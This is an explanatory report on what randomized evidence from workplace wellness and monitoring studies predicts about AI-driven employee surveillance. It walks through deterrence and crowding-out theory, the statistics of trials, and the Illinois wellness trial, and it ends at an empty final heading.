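# What randomized evidence on workplace wellness and monitoring programs predicts about AI-driven employee surveillance

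## AI monitoring at work and how its effects can be tested

Workplace monitoring means collecting information about workers in order to manage them. Supervisors have long done this by walking the floor or listening in on phone calls. Digital monitoring uses track cards, cameras, GPS devices and software that logs computer activity. AI-driven monitoring uses machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote) or a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to score, flag or judge workers.

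Companies that sell AI monitoring systems promise more output, better safety and healthier staff. Critics predict stress, resistance and resignations. Researchers have only recently begun to run experiments on these systems, but they have been running experiments for longer on wellness programs and older kinds of monitoring. Wellness programs offer health screening, questionnaires, activities or incentives meant to improve workers' health, and employers bought them with some of the same hopes. The question is how much of this earlier evidence applies to AI monitoring.

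### What employers collect, and what AI adds

*Digital Surveillance* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, sorts employee monitoring tools by workplace. Office employers use cameras, screenshots, and records of keystrokes, mouse movements and phone calls. Employers track drivers' location, speed and braking. Warehouses use scanners, cameras and wearable sensors.

Much of this monitoring doesn't require AI. A union representative at a large delivery company told the TUC, the British federation of trade unions, that when a worker stops for one minute, a yellow dot appears on a map and a manager is told. A GPS unit and a timer could do this, although the TUC classifies it as AI-powered surveillance.

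Call centers show more clearly what AI changes. In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) point out that supervisors used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls, whereas software can now analyse all of them. In November 2025 they surveyed more than 700 British call-center workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a conversation. Union representatives told them that sentiment scores can move the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Some centers let agents ask a manager to review a bad score, but in others a review is hard to get.

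Co-op Legal Services, the legal arm of a British grocery and funerals group, goes beyond monitoring mood. Its system, built on OpenAI's technology, assesses more than 50 aspects of each call about wills, probate and estates and gives managers pass and fail scores, according to a whistleblower's account in *The Guardian*, summarized in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026). The whistleblower called it "oppressive and dystopian". The company replied that reviewing every conversation lets it coach staff better and keep service consistent, and that it has received no formal complaints. *'You Are Being Watched'* (Tech Times UK, 2026), also citing *The Guardian*, reports that the monitoring was only a couple of months old in October 2026 and covered dozens of staff, and that Co-op also uses the data to look for ways to raise sales.

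Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, reported that in February 2026 Burger King was testing a headset voice assistant named Patty in 500 US restaurants. Patty recites recipes and warns managers when the drink machine runs low. It can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers. Burger King says the purpose is coaching and that it does not score individuals. If so, Patty is a borderline case under the definition above, though a system that can detect who said "please" is close to one that ranks employees by how often they say it.

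AI has started to take over part of supervisors' work in responding to drivers' behavior, as well as monitoring it. In June 2026, Netradyne, which sells in-cab cameras, added AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to respond automatically to what the cameras record. The company described this as a move from reporting what happened to driving "what should happen next" (quoted in Lockridge, 2026, *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response*).

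Amazon continuously tracks many of its warehouse workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software (Scientific American, *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*). In October 2026, Breese reported from internal documents that the company also appears to feed hundreds of data points into an AI model of union activity (*Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*). Such a model predicts what a workforce may do next, rather than measuring how fast someone packs boxes. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organize, told the Associated Press that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behavior (ABC News, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, 2026).

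### How common monitoring is

The best recent figures come from a survey that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in every EU country in 2024 and 2025. It covered over 70,000 workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that 37% of EU workers have their hours tracked automatically and 36% use cards that log entry, exit or movement. More intrusive monitoring is less common. Cameras monitor the activities of 14%, a similar share have their internet use monitored, and, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*, 12% say their employer monitors their calls or emails. Rates differ significantly between countries, and Suarez-Vergne, Hemmert and colleagues (2026) map these differences.

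None of these numbers covers AI-driven monitoring alone. The closest is for a category the Joint Research Centre designed for office work, which covers people whose employer monitors their activity on digital tools and uses automated systems to reward them or benchmark them against others. This category includes 9% of EU workers. Another 2% are subject to every main type of monitoring and automated management, so about 11% experience both digital activity monitoring and automated rewards or benchmarking. This is only a rough guide to AI-driven monitoring, because the automated systems may not use AI, and a truck driver monitored by an AI camera could easily fall into another category.

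American figures are higher. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Feel Good About Their Job Security but Not Their Pay* (2024) draws mainly on an October 2024 survey of 5,273 employed adults. Among those who were not self-employed, 54% said their employer monitors when they start and finish work, 44% said it monitors their messages, and 43% said it monitors how quickly they complete tasks. In an academic survey of nearly 1,300 US workers, published by Equitable Growth (2024), more than two-thirds were under some automated monitoring.

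The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of 15 tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. But the 15 tools include shift-scheduling software, and a firm counts as an adopter even if the tool applies to only a few of its staff. For monitoring tools alone, the European average was 67%.

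Worker surveys have the opposite weakness, since people cannot report monitoring they don't know about. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney say most Australian workers do not know how much they are monitored (Information Age, *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers*, 2026). The true figure for any given tool probably lies between what workers and managers report.

### What monitoring is supposed to do

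The case for monitoring is that it raises output, reduces misconduct and accidents, and protects workers' health. Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, told Scientific American that business leaders may believe close surveillance helps them identify top performers, raise efficiency and improve safety. Companies sometimes give figures for the claimed reductions in misconduct and accidents. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that collisions had fallen by 35% since the company put AI cameras in its delivery vans, and that speeding, tailgating and driving without a seatbelt had also declined. The health claims mostly concern wearables. Researchers whom GAO interviewed described devices that prompt an assembly-line worker to rest when the heart rate climbs too high, or warn an oil worker of chemicals and extreme heat.

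Critics' first concern is stress, which people GAO interviewed attributed to constant monitoring, not telling workers what data the employer collects, and using the data to make them work faster. Information Age reported that the Australian Workers Union described a warehouse where some staff reportedly had panic attacks before going in. The same article describes a young woman who had to stay on Zoom all through her working day and quit without another job lined up.

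Workers can resist monitoring openly. At Meta, more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against software that recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens, and the company paused it in June 2026, according to Tech Times UK. Meta wanted the data to train AI models, not to evaluate employees. Workers can also resist quietly, which is usually called gaming. They improve the metric without doing the work, for instance by tapping a key now and then while reading a book.

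Worse quality is the subtlest of the predicted harms. Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist, told the Associated Press that her employer timed her calls and appointments and questioned why she took so long with each patient, ABC News reported. She said many of her patients had chronic illnesses and some needed interpreters. Minutes per patient are easier to count than correctly adjusted prescriptions, and software that counts only minutes can show a gain while care gets worse.

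Seven of the 11 organizations GAO consulted said that monitoring for productivity can cause injuries by making people hurry, while eight said that monitoring for safety can prevent injuries. Both could be right, so a test of monitoring that ignores how the employer uses the data may find no overall effect because the two effects cancel out.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing monitored workers with unmonitored ones can give a misleading test of these claims if workers choose whether to be monitored. In a hypothetical courier firm with 1,000 drivers, half are careful and have 2 crashes a year per 100 drivers, while the other half are hurried and have 10. The firm buys dashboard cameras that have no effect, though nobody knows this. It asks for volunteers to use them, and 400 careful drivers and 100 hurried ones sign up.

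At the end of the year, the 500 drivers with cameras have had 18 crashes (3.6 per 100), and the 500 without have had 42 (8.4 per 100). The vendor can truthfully advertise that drivers with its camera crash 57% less often.

The whole gap is a selection effect, a difference caused by who joined, was chosen or stayed. If managers had instead put the cameras on 400 hurried drivers and 100 careful ones, to watch the worst, the two rates would swap and a useless camera would look dangerous. A researcher can try to correct for selection by comparing drivers of the same age and experience, but has no data on which drivers are hurried.

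Comparing the same firm before and after it installs cameras avoids the problem of volunteers, but weather, routes, training and staff also change from year to year. If all 1,000 drivers get cameras, and 250 of the hurried ones quit over them and are replaced by careful drivers, crashes could fall from 6 per 100 drivers to 4 without any individual driving differently. The firm may be happy with that result, but it doesn't show that cameras improve drivers, and the 250 who left are presumably still having crashes at other firms.

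Amazon's 35% is a before-and-after figure of this kind, and the statement gives no comparison group. The American Transportation Research Institute is inviting trucking companies to join a study of driver-facing cameras that will collect before-and-after safety figures, according to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras* (2026). Unless the institute finds a good comparison group, its results will be open to the same doubts, as well as the doubt that companies that volunteer may differ from those that don't.

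### Randomized trials and quasi-experiments

A randomized trial assigns cameras by chance. If a coin toss decides for each of the 1,000 drivers, each group gets about 250 careful and 250 hurried drivers. Without cameras, both groups would have had about 6 crashes per 100 drivers, so if the cameras have no effect, the crash rates should differ only by chance. Randomization also tends to balance factors that nobody thought to measure, which is the main reason to trust trials over statistical corrections. In workplace trials, researchers often randomize whole teams or depots, because colleagues talk to each other and share supervisors. The number of teams or depots then matters more than the number of people.

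Employers seldom toss coins, so much of the evidence comes from quasi-experiments, which use a rule change or a staggered rollout to form the comparison group. Say the courier firm installs cameras in its northern depots this year and its southern depots next year. Northern crashes fall from 7 per 100 to 5. Southern crashes, still without cameras, fall from 6 to 5. Something other than cameras evidently helped everyone. The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts the southern change from the northern one:

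(5 − 7) − (5 − 6) = −1

The estimate is one fewer crash per 100 drivers, compared with two fewer from the northern figures alone. It is reliable only if, without cameras, crash rates in the north would have changed as they did in the south. That is doubtful if the firm started in the north because of an unusually bad year there, since crash rates tend to fall after such a year anyway.

### The effect of the offer

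Even in a trial, people do not always follow their random assignment. Now suppose the camera halves a driver's crashes. The firm offers it to 500 drivers chosen at random, and half accept: 200 careful drivers and 50 hurried ones. Those 250 will have about 1.8 crashes per 100 drivers, while the 500 drivers without an offer will have 6. Comparing these two groups suggests that the camera prevents 70% of crashes. That estimate is too high because the hurried drivers, who crash more, mostly declined, so selection again biases the comparison.

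The remedy is to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, whether or not they took part. All 500 drivers with the offer will have about 5.1 crashes per 100, which is 0.9 per 100 (15%) fewer than the drivers without it. This difference is the effect of the offer, or the intention-to-treat effect. It estimates the result an employer can expect from a rollout in which some workers refuse or cover the camera.

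The effect of offering the camera, 0.9 fewer crashes per 100 drivers, understates the camera's effect on drivers who use it. If the offer changes nothing for those who refuse, researchers can divide 0.9 by the share who accepted, 0.5, to get 1.8 fewer crashes per 100 users. That is correct here, since these users had 1.8 crashes per 100 with the camera and would have had 3.6 without it.

### Luck, significance and the confidence interval

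Even with random assignment, the groups can differ by chance. Suppose the firm counts 26 crashes among the 500 drivers offered the camera and 30 among the 500 who weren't. If the camera did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, so this result is far from significant. A significant result isn't necessarily large or important. A study that checks 20 outcomes of a useless program will also, on average, find about one significant result by chance.

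The confidence interval is more informative. It is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated trials. For the courier firm, it runs from about 3.6 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to about 2 more. In this example, cameras halve crashes for everyone who uses them. The headline "cameras have no significant effect" would still be accurate, but a reader who took it to mean that cameras don't work would be mistaken.

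With the same crash rates and 20 times as many drivers, the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 0.2 fewer, and the effect would be significant. Measuring effects on rare events requires very large trials. An employer can learn within weeks whether monitored staff answer more calls, but a trial of the same size may provide almost no evidence about accidents.

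## What theory predicts when workers are watched

Economists usually explain monitoring as a remedy for moral hazard, a worker's incentive to act against the employer's interest when the act is hard to observe. For example, a courier can earn more by claiming an unworked hour of overtime, and the firm may never find out. The simplest models assume that the courier cares only about money and will cheat whenever it pays.

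### Deterrence

Say the false claim is worth $10 to the courier. Call this gain g. If the firm notices and acts, the courier keeps the $10 but loses a $200 bonus, the penalty L. The chance of this is the detection probability, p, so a false claim costs the courier pL on average. The courier cheats if

g > pL

With these numbers, the threshold is p = 10/200 = 5%. Cheating pays if the firm catches 4% of false claims, because the expected loss is $8, but not if it catches 10%, which raises the expected loss to $20. Economists call someone who reasons this way a "rational cheater". *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) cites a call-center field experiment whose results fit this description.

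Raising p from 10% to 100% would not change this courier's behavior. It would only affect couriers who would gain more than $20 by cheating. A firm that already checks a reasonable sample may therefore get little from checking everything, unless some workers have a lot to gain by cheating.

Couriers also have to guess the detection probability, p. If nobody acts on what a camera records, p is zero, but a new camera may still worry everyone for a month, until they learn that nobody looks at the footage.

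### False accusations

The formula above assumes that the firm never punishes an honest courier. Software that flags suspicious claims will sometimes flag good ones. Let q be the chance that a courier who did nothing wrong gets the penalty anyway. An honest courier now expects to lose qL and a cheating courier expects to lose pL, so cheating adds only the difference. The courier cheats if

g > (p − q)L

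Suppose p is 0.60 and q is 0.58. The deterrent is (0.60 − 0.58) × $200 = $4, so the courier still takes the $10. The system catches 60% of false claims, twelve times the 5% that was enough before. But an honest courier is almost as likely to lose the bonus, so the courier has little reason to be honest.

Suppose a supervisor replaces the software and reads one claim in ten. The supervisor spots 90% of the false claims in that sample and wrongly judges 5% of the honest ones false, so p is 9% and q is 0.5%. The deterrent is 0.085 × $200 = $17, which is still enough to deter this courier.

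More generally, if c is the share of claims checked, s is the chance that a check catches a false claim, and f is the chance that it wrongly flags an honest one, the deterrent is c(s − f)L. AI makes it easy to raise c, as in the call centers that went from sampling calls to analysing all of them. But c only multiplies the checks' accuracy, s − f, so if s and f are nearly equal, even checking every claim provides almost no deterrent.

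Letting workers appeal a bad score can also strengthen the deterrent, because q falls by more than p if reviews overturn more wrong penalties than right ones.

### Effort moves to what the employer measures

The courier above decides only whether to cheat, but most jobs involve several duties, some much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment. It models a worker who divides attention between tasks when pay can depend on how well each appears to go.

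A clinic pharmacist might have to choose between getting through appointments faster and checking prescriptions more carefully, and find the two equally tiring. On a fixed salary, the pharmacist has no financial reason to prefer either and may well choose a sensible mix. If the clinic then pays a small bonus for speed and nothing for care, each minute moved from care to speed earns the pharmacist money for no extra effort. In the extreme version of the model, the pharmacist gives all their attention to speed, however small the bonus. Real pharmacists have professional standards, so the shift would presumably be partial.

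Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should reward an activity less when the activities that compete with it are hard to measure. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. A fixed wage only works if people will do a decent amount of work without being rewarded for each piece. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which opponents said would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. They also describe factory workers who are paid by the piece and neglect the machines they share.

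An AI system might solve this problem by measuring more of the work, as Co-op's call-scoring software does, but whether it measures the important parts matters more than how many parts it measures. If a language model could measure how careful legal advice is as reliably as a stopwatch measures speed, the employer could reward both. If it instead detects phrases that careful advisers tend to use, advisers will learn to use those phrases without necessarily being more careful.

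Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to redesign jobs. The employer puts the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the other tasks in a second job with weak incentives. A warehouse could separate packing from training new staff. It's harder to see how a clinic would separate speed from care.

### Crowding out

Neither model accounts for the possibility that monitoring makes workers care less about the job. *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?* (Frey, 1993) argues that it can. Where employer and employee have an unwritten understanding, which Frey calls a psychological contract, the employee takes closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and does less. This loss of willing effort is called crowding out. Frey expected it to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring when the relationship between employer and employee is personal, and the disciplining effect to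 be stronger when it is impersonal.

The best-known laboratory test is Falk and Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). An agent received 120 points and could pass any number of them to a principal, who got double. Beforehand, the principal could leave the agent free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the game. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum, although a purely selfish agent would have given more. With a minimum of 5, the average transfer fell from about 25 points to 12, and with a minimum of 10 it fell from 23 to about 18. Only the minimum of 20 was high enough to raise the average, from about 17 to 25. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw control as a signal of distrust.

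The principal in this experiment removes options instead of raising the chance of catching anyone, and the agent has nothing to hide, so the experiment isn't really about monitoring. It shows that distrust can reduce workers' effort, but people might react differently to a camera.

The effect was also smaller in a replication. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums in four samples, with 476 participants in all. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit of forcing selfish agents to give something. In an extension that paid everyone a flat fee whatever they chose, the reduction in giving outweighed that benefit. People may overstate how badly they would react to control when their answer doesn't affect their pay, which is a reason for caution about surveys and hypothetical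 scenarios.

Whether control pays depends on the mix of people. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2015), in *Social Distance and Control Aversion*, use a similar game in which agents choose an effort from 1 to 10. In their model, the agent maximizes

own payoff + λ × effort

where λ stands for willingness to work for reasons other than money, and control can lower it. Each extra step of effort costs the agent more than the last: 1 point, then 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and so on. Take an agent whose λ is 7. This agent takes every step that costs less than 7 and stops at effort 6, which earns the principal 64 points. Suppose the principal now imposes a minimum effort of 3, and the agent resents this enough to halve λ to 3.5. The agent stops at effort 4, and the principal earns 41, a loss of 23. A selfish agent, with a λ of zero, goes from effort 1 to effort 3, and the principal earns 29 instead of 1, a gain of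 28. With these numbers, control pays unless more than about 55% of agents are of the resentful sort.

When Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer ran the game with students in a laboratory and over the internet, control was profitable in both settings. Agents reacted worse to it in the laboratory, where they had at least seen the other participants, and the difference did not fade with experience. This supports Frey and suggests that employers can monitor remote staff with less backlash, though part of the reason is that the online agents were less willing to exert effort to begin with.

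### A test with random checks

*Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (Dickinson and Villeval, 2004) came closer to workplace monitoring, because its principals chose the probability of a check. The study recruited 182 students in Lyon. Each agent had a minute to uncover a hidden curve on a screen by clicking, and was supposed to reach a height of 75. Reaching it in time required paying for faster steps, which cost 20 points on average. Agents earned 100 points unless a check found them short of the target, which cut their pay to 60, or to 20 if they had not reached 40. Stopping at 40 was free, so it saved an agent about 20 points but risked losing 40. The same deterrence formula applies, without false accusations, and it predicts that agents will aim for 75 when the chance of a check is above 50%.

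Checks generally increased effort. When the principal chose no checks, 18% of agents stopped below 40, compared with 4% when there was some chance of a check. But about a quarter of agents reached the full target even without checks, when a selfish agent would have made no effort. Some agents were therefore working willingly, and checks could have reduced that effort.

To test whether monitoring crowds out agents' willingness to work unprompted, Dickinson and Villeval had everyone play ten rounds with anonymous, changing partners and ten with a fixed partner, whom they first met in a five-minute chat about siblings, hobbies and music. In the half of the sessions where the principal's earnings rose with the agent's output, raising the chance of a check by 10 percentage points raised the height reached by about 1.1 among strangers and by almost exactly zero among pairs who had met. In the other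 sessions, where the principal got a fixed fee, checks raised output in both kinds of pairs. So crowding out appeared only when agents knew the principal and the principal profited from their effort, and even then it only offset the disciplining effect of checks and did not make them reduce output.

Selection may explain some of this. Principals chose more checks after a round of low output, so in a fixed pair the laziest agents would get the most checks, making checks look useless even if they help. The same doubt applies to a more striking difference. Among pairs who had met, principals earned an average of 93 points in rounds without checks and 68 in rounds where the chance of a check was above 50%. Some of the principals who chose no checks probably had agents who deserved that trust, and frequent checks were themselves expensive. Principals chose no checks in only 53 of 1,820 cases.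 As Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer point out, fixed partners also have a reputation to protect, regardless of friendship.

The paper's 2005 draft reported "no strong support for the crowding-out hypothesis", but the version published in 2008 found some evidence of crowding out once monitoring passed a threshold.

In a later pair of experiments, monitoring did no net harm. Boly (2010), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, gave people a real task in a Montreal laboratory and in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, where they did not know they were in an experiment. Two forms of monitoring each raised effort by similar amounts in both places. Higher wages had no effect. Perhaps these workers weren't inclined to repay generosity with effort, in which case there was little goodwill for monitoring to reduce.

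### Who stays, and on what terms

All of these experiments hold the workforce and the contract fixed. An employer who installs monitoring may end up changing both.

In the courier example, the accurate system catches 10% of false claims and never accuses anyone wrongly, so honest couriers lose nothing. Couriers who used to cheat now stop, which makes the job worth $10 less to them per claim, and some may leave. Both effects make the workforce more honest. The inaccurate system flags 60% of false claims (p = 0.60) and 58% of honest ones (q = 0.58). An honest courier expects to lose $116 per claim, while a cheating courier expects to lose $120 but gains $10, for a net loss of $110. All couriers therefore have a reason to quit, and honest couriers have a slightly stronger one.

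People who value privacy or autonomy may also leave, and theory doesn't predict whether they are better or worse workers than those who stay. Managers also select whom to monitor. De Rochambeau's *Essays on Development Economics* describes a trial on Liberian trucks in which managers assigned monitoring devices to the drivers they trusted least.

The penalty for misconduct is often dismissal, in which case L is how much more this job is worth to the worker than their next one. Deterring a $10 gain takes an L of $200 if the chance of being caught, p, is 5%, but only $20 if p is 50%. If monitoring raises p, an employer who used to pay well partly to make the job worth keeping can pay less. Misconduct would then stay the same, and the employer would gain by paying lower wages.

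Better measurement can also lead employers to tie pay more closely to results. Workers dislike risk, and a noisy measure makes performance pay risky. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, with a single task, the best share of each extra dollar of output to pay the worker is

α = 1 / (1 + rσ²C″)

Here r is the worker's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and C″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If r times C″ equals 1, cutting the error variance from 4 to 1 raises α from 20% to 50%. Better measurement may therefore turn salaries into commissions and some employees into contractors. Holmstrom and Milgrom also predict that firms will restrict personal business during working hours most severely where they can't measure results, so a firm that measures results well has less need to restrict how workers spend their time.

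In a before-and-after study, the effects of a new pay scheme can therefore look like effects of monitoring, as can the effects of a change in staff.

### Where the predictions conflict

| | Deterrence | Multitasking | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the employer monitors | Improves if the monitoring is accurate | Improves | May get worse |
| Work nobody measures | Stays the same | Gets worse | Gets worse |
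| Workers who react most | Those with the most to gain by cheating | Those with important duties that are hard to measure | Those who were doing more than they had to |
| A familiar boss instead of a distant one | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Makes the reaction worse |

If monitored agents handle more calls, the result fits both deterrence and multitasking, and only a separate measure of quality can tell them apart. If quality falls, the result fits both multitasking and crowding out. Monitoring quality too can separate these two explanations. Quality should then recover under multitasking, whereas under Frey's crowding-out account the extra monitoring could make it worse.

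Frey's theory does not clearly predict whether AI monitoring would backfire more or less than human monitoring. Software is impersonal, so workers may resent its scores less than they would resent a suspicious manager, and the monitoring would then backfire less. But a firm that replaces supervisors with software may weaken the relationships that made people willing to do more than the minimum. That loss could be gradual, so a trial lasting a few weeks would probably not detect it.

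## Randomized trials of workplace wellness programs

Two large randomized trials of wellness programs followed employees long enough to look for slow effects, one for 30 months and the other for three years. Few wellness programs monitor people at work, so the trials provide little evidence on how workers react to monitoring, but they show how badly an employer can misjudge a product that only volunteers use.

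According to Miller's *Do Wellness Programs Work?* (2019), the economists Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song combined earlier studies in 2010 and found that wellness programs returned about three dollars for every dollar spent. They warned that many of those studies lacked a good control group. Baicker and Song later ran one of the two randomized trials and found no savings.

### The Illinois study

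*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports on a trial at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Before the trial, the university didn't offer its staff health screenings or pay them to join wellness activities, so the researchers could introduce a program, iThrive, from scratch.

In July 2016 the researchers invited all 12,459 employees who were eligible for benefits to fill in a 15-minute survey for a $30 gift card. They randomly chose 3,300 of the 4,834 who completed it to get access to iThrive and used the other 1,534 as a control group.

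Each year, people in the invited group could attend a health screening on campus and complete an online questionnaire about their habits. Those who did both could then take one wellness activity in the fall and another in the spring, such as tai chi, a weight management class or a telephone service for quitting tobacco. They could do all of this on paid time. The rewards were also randomly assigned. In the first year, employees earned $0, $100 or $200 for completing the screening and questionnaire, and $25 or $75 for each activity.

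The researchers published their main outcomes and methods in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. An outside researcher also replicated the analysis.

In the first year, 56% of the invited group completed the screening and questionnaire, 27% finished a fall activity and 22% finished a spring one. In the second year, when the rewards were smaller, 39% completed the questionnaire and 10% finished a spring activity. The first-year rates were higher than most employers achieve, so unusually low interest can't explain the results.

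Cash rewards increased participation in the screening, but the second $100 had less effect than the first. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Workplace Wellness Program in Illinois*, a summary by a research center that promotes randomized trials, reports that 47% of employees completed the screening for no reward, 59% for $100 and 63% for $200. For every 100 employees, a $100 reward costs the employer $5,900 and adds 12 participants, at about $490 each. Doubling the reward costs another $6,700 and adds four more, at almost $1,700 each.

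### Who joined

Jones and colleagues used insurance claims from before the program began to check whether participants already differed from invited employees who did not take part. In the previous 13 months, participants' medical care had cost $115 a month less, a large gap when the average was $479. About 16% of participants had run in one of the local road races, compared with about 7% of nonparticipants. Participants had also used the campus gym more.

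Participants were also 5 percentage points more likely than nonparticipants to have had at least some medical spending, so they weren't simply the healthiest employees. The program seems to have appealed more to people who see a doctor occasionally than to those with very high medical bills or none. Employees at the top and bottom of the pay scale were also less likely to participate.

Participants compared less favorably on measures of work. They were less likely to report working more than 50 hours a week, and those who finished an activity had taken more sick leave. Jones and colleagues suggest that less productive employees may find it easier to spare the time. Simply comparing participants with nonparticipants would therefore make the program appear to have cut medical bills and shortened working weeks, when both differences existed before it started.

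### An apparent saving from a program that does nothing

Imagine a firm with 1,000 employees. Medical care costs $3,000 a year each for 700 of them and $13,000 each for the other 300, so the average is $6,000. The firm buys a wellness program that costs $200 per participant and has no effect on anyone's health. Of the 500 people who join, 420 have low medical costs and 80 have high costs.

| | Low-cost employees | High-cost employees | Average medical cost |
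|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 420 | 80 | $4,600 |
| Nonparticipants | 280 | 220 | $7,400 |

The firm has spent $100,000 and saved nothing, but the vendor can report a saving of $14 for every dollar spent because participants cost $2,800 less than nonparticipants.

If the firm had instead offered the program to 500 employees chosen at random, both halves would have averaged about $6,000, and there would have been no saving.

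Matching participants with nonparticipants who had similar medical bills last year would correct the first comparison here. In a real firm, though, last year's bills don't show who is about to quit smoking or put off seeing a doctor.

### What the Illinois program changed

After one year, the invited group differed significantly from the control group on only two of the 42 outcomes that Jones and colleagues examined. Invited employees, who had been offered a health screening, were about 4 percentage points more likely to say they had ever had one, and 5.7 points more likely to say that management made health and safety a priority. Their better opinion of management had faded by the second year.

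Medical spending averaged $580 a month per person in the invited group and $569 in the control group, a difference well within the range of chance. The two groups also took similar amounts of sick leave, used the gym about equally often and were equally likely to run in the local races. Promotions and departures did not differ significantly either.

No clear benefit had appeared after 30 months. By then, 36% of employees had been promoted and 20% had left, with almost no difference between the groups. After the researchers capped the largest medical bills to keep them from distorting the average, spending was $6 a month higher in the invited group, with a 95% confidence interval from $34 lower to $45 higher.

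The evidence on productivity is weaker than the evidence on spending. Universities don't measure most employees' output, so the researchers combined sick leave, pay raises, promotions, job satisfaction and job searching into an index. The index showed no effect, but it could have missed small improvements, because a librarian who became slightly better at the job might not get a raise for it within 30 months.

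*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs, and Medical Use* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) compared the two groups' physical health at screenings 12 and 24 months after the random draw. It found no significant effect on weight, waist size, blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. It also found no significant effect on diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol, or on visits to doctors and hospitals. The confidence interval at 24 months excludes an average fall in systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) of more than about 1.5 points from a level of 122.

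The program did change what people believed about their health. At the start of each screening, employees estimated their chances of being obese or having high cholesterol, high blood pressure or high blood sugar.

 

Taken together, these estimates were slightly but significantly more optimistic in the invited group. After a year, for example, invited employees put their chance of high blood pressure at 29% on average, compared with 32% in the control group. About half of each group had a reading of at least 130/80, the study's cut-off. Employees may have had a higher cut-off in mind, but the program seems to have made them more confident about their health without improving it. After two years, 92% of the invited group said they had a primary care doctor, compared with 86% of the control group.

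These health results are limited because only about 36% of each group came to the 24-month screening. The control group could also attend the follow-up screenings, which may have slightly narrowed later differences. Effects on rare events remain uncertain, and the data are compatible with a meaningful drop in emergency visits, from 0.28 to 0.18 per person over two years.

### From the offer to the participants

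All these results are effects of being offered a program. To estimate the effect on participants, Jones and colleagues essentially divided the effect of the offer by the share who took part, as in the dashboard camera example.

The effect on participants is the effect of the offer divided by the participation rate, which has to be measured among the same people as the outcome. In the whole invited group, 56% took part, but people who answer follow-up surveys are also more likely to join programs. The published estimates imply that about 65% of those who answered had taken part. The offer raised the share who reported ever having had a screening by 3.9 percentage points, so the effect on participants was 3.9 / 0.65 = 6 percentage points.

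The division increases the effect and its uncertainty by the same proportion, so it can't make an insignificant result significant. The effect of the offer on monthly spending was $11, with a standard error (a measure of the likely size of chance differences) of $49. For participants, the effect was $18, with a standard error of $79.

The assumption that the offer has no effect on people who turn it down is reasonable for cholesterol but more doubtful for opinions of management, because an employee who never goes to tai chi may still think better of an employer who offers it.

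### The same program without the control group

Jones and colleagues also treated their first-year data as observational, ignoring the control group. They compared participants with nonparticipants inside the invited group, as many earlier studies had done, and adjusted for differences in earlier spending, pay, age, habits and other characteristics.

| First-year outcome | Participants minus nonparticipants | The same, adjusted | Randomized estimate for participants, adjusted |
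|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$52 |
| Ran in a local race | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Left the job | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points |

None of the randomized estimates is significant. The non-randomized ones describe a very successful program, with lower medical bills, fitter employees and fewer departures.

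Adjustment removed only about a quarter of the gap in spending, even though the researchers knew far more about their subjects than most employers do. The remaining gap, a saving of $104 a month, lies outside the 99% confidence interval of the randomized estimate. The gap in departures could easily exist even if the program had no effect, since someone about to leave has little reason to fast for a blood test and fill in a questionnaire.

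The non-randomized spending estimate for Illinois also resembles those from earlier non-randomized studies, so that method alone would have made the program look successful, as it did in the earlier studies. Illinois was therefore probably not an unusual workplace where wellness programs happen to fail.

### Why the trial excludes most earlier estimates

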